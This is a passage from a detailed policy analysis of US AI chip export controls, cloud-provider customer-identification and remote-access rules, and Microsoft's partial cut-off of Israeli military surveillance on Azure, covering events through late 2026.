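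Malaysia is the hardest case to judge. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and the rule would have prevented much of that growth. But ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, so a rule meant to keep advanced computing power from Chinese companies could hardly have exempted Malaysia.

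The rule's timing probably hurt it more than the arguments against it. The Biden administration published it in its last week, leaving its successor four months to cancel it before anyone had to comply. Few companies had spent much on meeting the conditions, and none depended on the rule for its business. FedRAMP, by contrast, has assessors who earn fees from it and certified providers who would lose an advantage if it disappeared.

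Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without repealing it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine this. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded a year after the announcement that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

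The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against a rule that the government had publicly abandoned, because it was still law and the time limit for penalties is five years. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The government did not formally repeal the old rule until November 2026, 18 months after announcing that it was abandoning it.

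Congress could have made the conditions more durable by putting them in a statute, which an agency cannot cancel. Without a statute, BIS would have done better to immediately bring into force the conditions that were cheaper to meet, such as the twice-yearly count of chips, so that the next administration inherited a working system.

### The approvals for the Gulf

While the general rule was unsettled, the US government approved large sales one buyer at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-owned one in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. It said both would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

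By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, so each company could buy more than two and a half times what would have been the Diffusion Rule's default limit for an entire country in the middle group. A validated company could also have bought that many chips under the rule, but not until 2026 and only under the published conditions.

The conditions for G42 and Humain are much harder to examine, because US law treats information from licence applications as confidential and the department has not published the licences. The most detailed public account of the Gulf projects is *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, which is an interested party. The firm discloses that it works on the accelerators of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, and that its team helped design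 G42's security arrangements while at a previous employer.

As an example of outside monitoring in these deals, the Commerce Department approved the firm as a "third-party security consultant" at KAUST, which built its controls directly from the conditions in its export licence. G42 runs its controlled chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which the US government has validated. The name suggests that the chips are separate from the company's other systems, but it is unclear from the name alone whether they have their own hall, with its own doors and guards, or only their own network.

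Customer screening is equally hard to assess from outside. The 2024 programme's published examples are probably the best guide to what American officials ask for: no access for people who work for countries of concern, a limit on computing power for certain customers, and inspections. Nobody outside the deals can tell which of these G42 or Humain accepted, how often they report, or what would lead the US government to stop deliveries.

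Alvarez & Marsal argues that the controls did not hold the projects back. KAUST's supercomputer met its deadlines and ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026, which is reasonable evidence that a secure supercomputer can be fast. However, the conditions are meant to ensure that the monitor would notice a forbidden user, and these results provide no evidence of that.

The firm also concedes that both projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state, years of planning and individually negotiated terms. It doubts that the next large projects will have them, and it proposes a more standard route with a permanent role for outside overseers. The proposal is sensible, although firms like Alvarez & Marsal would earn money from it.

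### H200 sales to China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy towards China itself. Its default had been to refuse licences for advanced chips, but it now considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the Blackwell chips that G42 and Humain may buy. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

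The rule sets these main conditions:

- Testing: an independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment before it leaves, using a sample that the laboratory chooses. It may have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller.
- Volume: exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the computing power that American customers have received in the same product since it went on sale.
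- Supply: the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Customers: the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely and keep out military and other prohibited users. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If American customers have received a million H200s, for example, Chinese buyers can receive up to 500,000. The limit rises only when Americans buy more H200s, so it will stop rising once they switch to newer chips.

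The testing condition is strict, but it covers what is easiest to verify. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims, but it can't confirm who will use the chip in China. The rule requires a description of the buyer's physical security but sets no minimum standard. A data centre in China may therefore face looser written requirements than one in Malaysia would have faced under the Diffusion Rule, which required guards and banned windows. BIS says it will routinely check exporters' certifications but doesn't say how.

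Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American customs on their way to China because they must be tested in the United States. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips with similar specifications, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Together the two measures appear to give the US government a share of each sale. Covington adds that BIS still applies a presumption of denial to re-exports of the same chips to China from other countries, so an exporter can't avoid US testing by shipping directly from Taiwan.

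BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but sales were slow to start. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them. Part of the reason was that China itself resisted foreign chips, and a US licence can't make it allow imports.

### Checking where a chip is

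All these conditions depend on the chips staying where the licence says they are, and often they don't. Alvarez & Marsal cites an April 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Inspectors can count chips only on the day they visit, so several proposals would have the chips report their own location. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location reporting in July 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required a location-reporting mechanism on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also have made exporters tell BIS about chips that had been diverted. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing monitoring software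 that could show operators where their chips were, but customers would choose whether to install it.

Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre and is easy to fake, so the most practical method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

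A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. For a server in Singapore, this would rule out mainland China, since even Hainan, in the far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so tampering with the connection only makes the chip look further away.

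The method can't be used to reliably distinguish a chip in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia when the server is in Singapore, so it couldn't have enforced the 7 per cent limit for each country. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could leave the key in Singapore and move the chip. A chip with no internet connection can't respond to the server. That should be a reason to send an inspector, but not proof of smuggling, because the safest data centres also cut their connections.

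Location checks would also miss remote use, because the chip never moves. A company in Shanghai can rent an accelerator in Malaysia and use it over the internet.

### The replacement rule of November 2026

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to a BIS (2026) press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. Dille (2026) describes it in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid allegations about a Chinese spy linked to one of the company's customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

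The new rule drops the general licence requirement for every destination, along with the country quotas and location percentages. Under its main new control, which applies worldwide, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction can also apply to chips already in place if the operator starts serving such customers. This gives the US government leverage over an operator long after the chips are delivered, provided it can find out who the customers are.

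Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips will move on to China. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but their shipments must be reported, monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

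Malaysia is therefore under licensing again, 18 months after Washington dropped the rule that would have set quotas for it. US concern about diversion has continued despite the change of president. Malaysia has also started to regulate data centres itself. Shortly before the new rule appeared, its trade minister said they would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If the government compares those figures, it could notice missing chips more easily than an official in Washington, because a hall that draws much less power than its listed accelerators need probably doesn't contain them.

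Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule removes the authorisation for validated data centres. The 19 published security conditions are gone too, though BIS can still attach security conditions to individual licences. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still restore some of the published conditions.

### General rules and private deals

The strongest argument for private deals is that they delivered chips under some form of control, while the Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Negotiators can also tailor conditions to each site. A university supercomputer with a few hundred known researchers requires different checks from a commercial cloud with thousands of customers, and a general rule would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

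Deals can be slow, though. The Gulf projects took years of planning and the attention of heads of state, and a medium-sized operator in Thailand can't expect that attention. Under the Diffusion Rule, such an operator could have read the conditions, hired an assessor and started building before applying. Under the November rule, many more operators need individual licences from BIS, so delays seem likely unless BIS gets more staff or adopts standard terms.

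Secrecy is the more serious weakness. The Diffusion Rule's text was public, so CSIS could calculate within weeks what it meant for Malaysia and Oracle. Nobody can do the same for Humain, because the terms are secret. Secret terms also make it easier for a government to relax a security condition in return for something unrelated, such as a promise to invest in American factories. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened in the Gulf.

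Neither project-specific licence conditions nor the Diffusion Rule is clearly better for verification. A consultant who works at one site for years may learn more about it than an assessor who visits annually. But when BIS relies on secret conditions and a monitor chosen for one project, other governments have little reason to trust the result. The Diffusion Rule at least required assessors from a recognised list and a standard that other assessors could apply.

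One compromise is to publish the security conditions and negotiate only the quantity of chips and the delivery dates. Each approval could state how many chips the buyer may have, who monitors them and which breaches would stop deliveries, without revealing prices or customers' names. Under the November rule, according to Holland & Knight, exports to the UAE need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list. If BIS published the requirements for joining that list, operators in Malaysia or Brazil could offer to meet them.

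## Customer identification and remote-access rules for cloud providers

A company barred from buying an advanced chip can often rent access to one. US export law controls exports of goods, software and technology, and a customer who runs a program on a remote accelerator seems to receive none of these. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies assumed that selling computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). To enforce a rule against renting to particular customers, someone has to know who the customers are, and the provider is the obvious candidate.

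### What Chinese companies rent

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes several cases of Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

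Tan also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. This is weaker evidence than the commercial leases, because the entities may not have obtained access. Chinese companies probably also rent chips inside the United States, but there is little information about this. They may prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

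According to Tan, INF Tech's leased chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent's lease of 15,000 B200s, equal to about 34,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion, is enough for a very large training run.

### Providers as intermediaries

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the rule that banks must verify who their clients are. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI. Under the scheme, providers would identify customers who use very large amounts of compute, keep records, and report customers who match risk profiles set by the government.

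They opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud access because a provider can cut off a renter at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They also wanted providers to make sure each customer was a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system trying to copy itself couldn't rent machines on its own.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded the idea into four roles for providers:

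- Securer: protect model weights and customers' data from theft.
- Record keeper: record how much compute each customer uses.
- Verifier: confirm customers' identities and check some of their claims, such as whether a training run stayed below a legal threshold.
- Enforcer: refuse or cut off customers who break the rules.

Cloud providers' customer checks are comparable to those in aviation, where airlines keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. But a cloud provider that turns a customer away might lose a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas an airline loses one fare. Providers would therefore need to face a penalty for ignoring reasons to refuse a customer.

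Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to companies that supply their own compute, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal. Google, for example, would then keep records on its own use, and an outside authority would have to check them.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer without reading the customer's data. To bill a customer, it needs to know which chips were reserved, for how long, and who is paying. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while demand for a service that answers users rises and falls during the day. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably tell training from inference and estimate the compute used, although customers might try to disguise their work.

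Egan and Heim propose converting the chip-hours on the bill into a total number of operations:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that, it performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for 96 days. A provider that doesn't know what percentage of the peak rate a customer achieves can assume 100 per cent to get an upper limit on the number of operations performed.

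A cloud customer's bill doesn't show what a model is for. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't currently verify what data went into a model, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code and data. A model for discovering drugs and one for choosing military targets could look the same to the provider. Providers can help find large training runs, but someone else therefore has to decide which ones are dangerous.

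### The proposed rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made some of these roles compulsory. It would have required US infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The rule rested on two presidential orders. One from January 2021 called for identity checks, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. The 2023 order set the threshold at 10^26 operations on a large cluster in a single data centre until the department chose its own criteria. A customer could have avoided the threshold by splitting a training run between two data centres, even if one provider owned both. The scheme did not cover American customers, although Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record the largest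 ones too.

Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the proposal came too late in the Biden administration to survive the change of president. The department had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The 2021 order, which Trump had signed in his first term, could still have supported the identity checks, but the department doesn't seem to have finalised those either.

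### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act would amend the underlying statute so that BIS could require licences for remote access and penalise violations, as it does for exports.

EIN Presswire's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* summarises the first version of the bill, which dates from 2024. The House of Representatives passed that version with other bills on China, but it stalled in the Senate. On 12 January 2026 the House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports that the Senate had still not passed the bill by mid-November.

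The Act would forbid rentals only if BIS wrote rules to do so. Its main advantage is that those rules could cover data centres inside the United States. When an American company installs chips in Virginia, nobody has exported them, so BIS has few ways to control who rents them.

A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This could help providers that want to report a customer but fear breaking the law by doing so, though it would do little about providers that choose not to report because they want the revenue.

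### How BIS acted without the new law

BIS went ahead with the November 2026 rule on rented chips before Congress had passed the Act. The rule's threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), the unit used for the Diffusion Rule's quotas. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed it. Tencent's lease is 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's is about seven times the threshold if its chips are B200s.

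Chip sellers must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. BIS uses Nvidia's control over supply to pressure operators that its own officials would struggle to inspect.

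According to Mint, Nvidia had already told customers that it wouldn't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. An operator with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's policy, but the new rule requires a licence for anything above 757.

WilmerHale describes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content but don't generate content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Compliance with this exception will be hard to check, because a bill for chip-hours doesn't show whether a customer is recommending videos or training a language model.

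Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threat may do little to deter an operator whose data centre is full and whose customers have signed for seven years.

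The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. A provider facing a penalty could cite this support as evidence that BIS lacked the power.

BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than 50 per cent of the centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. In May 2026 Tan had called the rental arrangements "perfectly legal", and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Operators that relied on BIS's earlier advice seem to have a good defence for what they did before November, but not for what they do now.

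Congress may soon settle the question of BIS's power. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies to chips in overseas data centres. These provisions were not yet law when Eastland wrote, but they have a good chance of passing because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

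Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That change needn't hurt the Remote Access Security Act, which has had support from both parties, but if the bill lapses, its sponsors will have to start again.

Until Congress also acts on American data centres, the November rule may make it easier for a Chinese company to rent a large cluster in Virginia than in Malaysia. Tan had warned that blocking access only to data centres abroad would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones.

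### A training run divided among three providers

Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A company in Shanghai plans a run of about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, which would take 54,000 H100s 100 days on the assumptions above. It sets up three subsidiaries, and each one rents from a different provider:

| Provider | Name on the contract | Rental | Operations | Share of threshold |
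|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore subsidiary | 18,000 H100s for 100 days | 6.2 × 10^25 | 62% |
| B | Dubai subsidiary | 18,000 H100s for 100 days | 6.2 × 10^25 | 62% |
| C | Dublin subsidiary | 18,000 H100s for 100 days | 6.2 × 10^25 | 62% |
| All three | Shanghai parent | 54,000 H100s for 100 days | 1.9 × 10^26 | 187% |

If a company splits a training run across three cloud providers, each provider could keep perfect records and still find nothing to report. Running the three sites at the same time is technically difficult because they have to exchange model updates over long distances. The company could instead use the providers one after another, copying the unfinished model from each to the next. Even a ten-terabyte file would take only about 22 hours to copy at one gigabit a second. The run would last 300 days instead of 100, but it would need no special training method.

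Now suppose that providers must send the Commerce Department a record of every customer that uses more than 10^25 operations. Officials could add up the three records and see that the total exceeds 10^26. But they would need to know that the three customers shared owners, directors or a source of payment. Without reliable identity checks, the customers would appear to be unrelated companies.

The total wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the rules, since a large group might really be training three separate models, but it would justify asking the parent company for an explanation. To stay below 10^25 operations at each provider, the company would need at least 19 providers, and few have thousands of accelerators to spare.

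Egan and Heim recommend that providers collaborate to prevent this sort of evasion, and that officials issue guidance on what providers may share under competition law. Sending the records to a government office would probably be better than exchanging them directly, because rival providers wouldn't see each other's customer lists.

The November rule applies differently here because it measures the computing capacity a customer can use, not the total operations in a training run. Each subsidiary's 18,000 chips are about 24 times the limit. To stay under the limit, the company would have to divide its 54,000 chips among at least 72 data centres.

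BIS also counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including over digital connections. It's less clear whether three independent providers count as linked if only the customer's own software connects them. The limit applies only if someone discovers the Shanghai parent. Tan notes that shell companies can hide owners and virtual private networks can hide users' locations.

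### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Customers may worry that providers will spy on them. Egan and Heim reply that a scheme based on chip-hours requires no extra intrusion because providers already have the usage data. That is true of collecting the data, but a company that accepts Amazon knowing how much compute it rents may still object to Amazon telling the US government. Foreign customers have more reason to object, since US law already lets intelligence agencies collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad.

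Limiting reports to very large customers would help. Heim and colleagues also hope that further work on confidential computing will let customers prove particular facts about a training run without revealing their code or data. A European ministry with sensitive data might still prefer a provider outside American jurisdiction.

The cost of the checks depends heavily on the threshold. At 10^26 operations, the scheme would cover a small number of customers who each spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thorough ownership check would cost very little by comparison. The November rule is more demanding because BIS adds up the access of all Chinese-owned companies at a data centre. Ten modest customers could jointly exceed the limit, so an operator has to ask each customer about its ownership. Tan expects providers to do most of this work, because BIS already struggles to enforce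 its hardware rules.

If only the United States required identity checks, some customers might move to foreign providers with weaker checks. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by several countries essential. The November rule avoids part of the problem by tying its limit to the chips, so a customer who leaves AWS for a Malaysian provider will face the same limit if that provider uses Nvidia's accelerators.

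The provider could switch to Chinese chips, but Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. The argument about lost customers is therefore fairly weak now, but it will get stronger if Chinese production grows. China could also retaliate. It makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs, and restricted exports of rare earths after the United States widened its export controls in 2025.

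### Thresholds and better algorithms

If algorithms keep improving at the rate Egan cites in her later report, the Shanghai company could wait instead of using the three subsidiaries. After a little over seven months, training a model of the same capability would take less than 10^26 operations, and the company could train it with one provider without triggering a report.

Egan and Heim anticipated this and called for the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. If the government only wants to know about the most advanced models, it can leave the threshold alone or even raise it as training runs grow. But to keep a particular capability from a particular customer, it has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

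After two years at that rate, about 3,600 H100s could reach the lowered threshold in 100 days. Many more companies and universities can afford a cluster of that size, so the scheme would lose the narrow focus that made it cheap and relatively private.

Reporting thresholds for training also miss companies that rent chips to run a finished model or adapt an existing one. Egan and Heim deliberately left large-scale use of finished models out of their proposal. A limit on capacity, like the one in the November rule, covers both training and use. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would exceed that limit unless the company used them only to recommend products or content.

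## Rights-based conditions: Microsoft's cloud and Israeli military surveillance

The US rules on rented chips require a provider to know who its customer is, but to protect people outside the contract, it would also have to know what the customer does to them. In the best-documented case, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft cut off part of the service in September 2025 under its own contract terms, without an order from any public authority.

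### What Unit 8200 kept on Azure

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation in August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained. By this account, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then built the unit a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Azure let it keep those of millions of people. The stated ambition was "a million calls an hour".

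By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of Israeli units bought Azure services, so Unit 8200's share is unknown. Three anonymous intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft later found evidence of the Dutch storage, but the claim about airstrikes depends on those sources.

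The Israeli military replied that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law in countering terrorism. Several of the intelligence sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by picking up people who talked about carrying out attacks. Sariel's interest dated from 2015, when Palestinians unknown to the security services carried out a series of stabbings. A list of known suspects is little use against such attackers, which explains why he wanted to record everyone. After publication, the military also denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statements that the services it sells to Israel's defence ministry include Azure.

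### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated once, after earlier press reports and employee protests. In May 2025 it announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

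The August articles led to a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced its first results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith 2025). He reported evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to one unit, citing its standard terms of service, which forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

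Smith did not state publicly that the unit had broken this term. But Microsoft apparently told Israeli officials in private that Unit 8200 had violated the terms by storing the recordings, according to a Guardian report cited in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

Microsoft and Covington worked from Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages in both the investigation and its follow-up, and did not open the stored files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

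The cut-off was narrow. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against Microsoft's work for Israel, called it "a small subset of services to only one unit" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, also reported that Microsoft remained a key supplier to the military, but that Unit 8200 had lost powerful tools for analysing data. The cut-off also came late. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reported that up to 8,000 terabytes had left the Dutch data centre soon after the August articles, possibly for AWS. Although Microsoft could stop selling the service, it had no way to make the unit delete the recordings.

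### What followed in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), Microsoft had examined whether his office was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several governance managers reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business.

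Microsoft closed the case in June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the September findings unchanged. Microsoft announced stricter human-rights reviews before national-security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply, more guidance for employees, and an anonymous channel for raising concerns. It also said it would re-examine how it handles employees' security clearances in certain countries. This last step could be important because an engineer with a foreign clearance may be legally unable to tell headquarters what a project is for.

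Microsoft made these changes to its own procedures and could drop them. In December 2025 its shareholders had rejected a proposal to assess whether its human-rights checks worked, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. Office and Windows licences have continued. Globes reported that the defence ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, after moving much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

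### How Project Nimbus rules out a cut-off

Amazon and Google may not be free to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The contract forbids them to restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their own terms, according to leaked Finance Ministry documents reported by +972 Magazine and its partners. The companies would reportedly face heavy financial penalties for any such restriction. Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

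A second clause applies when a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret. The company must send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours. The amount in shekels is the country's dialling code followed by zeros, so 1,000 shekels means the United States (+1) and 3,900 means Italy (+39). If identifying the country would break the secrecy order, the company pays 100,000 shekels instead, so Israel learns that there has been an order but not which country it came from.

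Amazon denies having any process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google said any suggestion that it had acted illegally was false. It maintains that its acceptable use policy governs the contract, but declined to say which Israeli demands it had accepted. Israel's Finance Ministry denied making companies break the law, and kept the terms confidential. If the leaked documents are accurate, the contract takes priority over Google's policy, so the policy offers Palestinians little protection.

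A contract can override a company's terms of service, but not a statute. Israeli officials seem to have understood this, since according to one document their demands "might collide" with American law. A company legally required to suspend a service would have a defence if Israel sued it for breach of contract, though an Israeli court might not accept it. Under Nimbus, Amazon and Google also agreed to build data centres in Israel, away from foreign regulators, which reduces the risk of a suspension. The contract runs until May 2028, and Israel can extend it by up to 132 months, to 2039, according to Bianet's *İşgali dijitalleştirmek*, which summarises a report by the research group Who Profits.

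### Whether any law required Microsoft to act

Of the five possible legal grounds, EU data protection law fits the facts best, but it mostly covers how a provider handles data, not why its customer collected the data.

| Legal hook | Would it have applied? | Who could enforce it? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Yes, but they create no legal duty | Nobody | None |
| EU due diligence directive | No | National supervisors, from July 2029 | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
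| EU dual-use regulation | Probably not | National export authorities | Refusal of a licence; penalties set by each country |
| EU data protection law | Yes, for Microsoft's own duties | The Irish regulator and the courts | An order to stop; fines of up to 2 or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover; damages |
| US export controls | Only if the US government had added a new restriction | The Commerce Department | Refusal of licences; fines and prosecution for violations |

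Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should look for harm linked to their services through business relationships, including those with governments. A company that finds such harm should use its influence to stop it and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, adds that conflict areas call for heightened checks. This guidance fits the Azure case well. But Microsoft already claimed to follow the Principles when its first review found nothing wrong, and no outside body could order it to look again.

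#### The due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 was supposed to turn much of this into law by requiring companies to identify and address human-rights harm in their own operations and their "chain of activities". In February 2026 the EU passed amendments, called the Omnibus, that narrowed the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Microsoft easily qualifies, but companies don't have to comply until July 2029.

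Even then, the directive would probably miss a case like this one. On the customer side, the chain of activities includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store a company's products on its behalf. An intelligence agency that rents storage does none of these things for Microsoft. A lawyer could argue that running the Dutch servers is one of Microsoft's own operations, which the directive does cover. That argument has some chance of succeeding, but it would extend the directive to customer relationships that lawmakers left out.

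In 2022, well before the articles appeared, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German due diligence laws could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. Those laws also focus on a company's own business and its suppliers, so the ministry may have overstated the danger. Still, its warning suggests that a law explicitly covering customers would have influenced where Unit 8200 put its data.

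#### Export rules on surveillance technology

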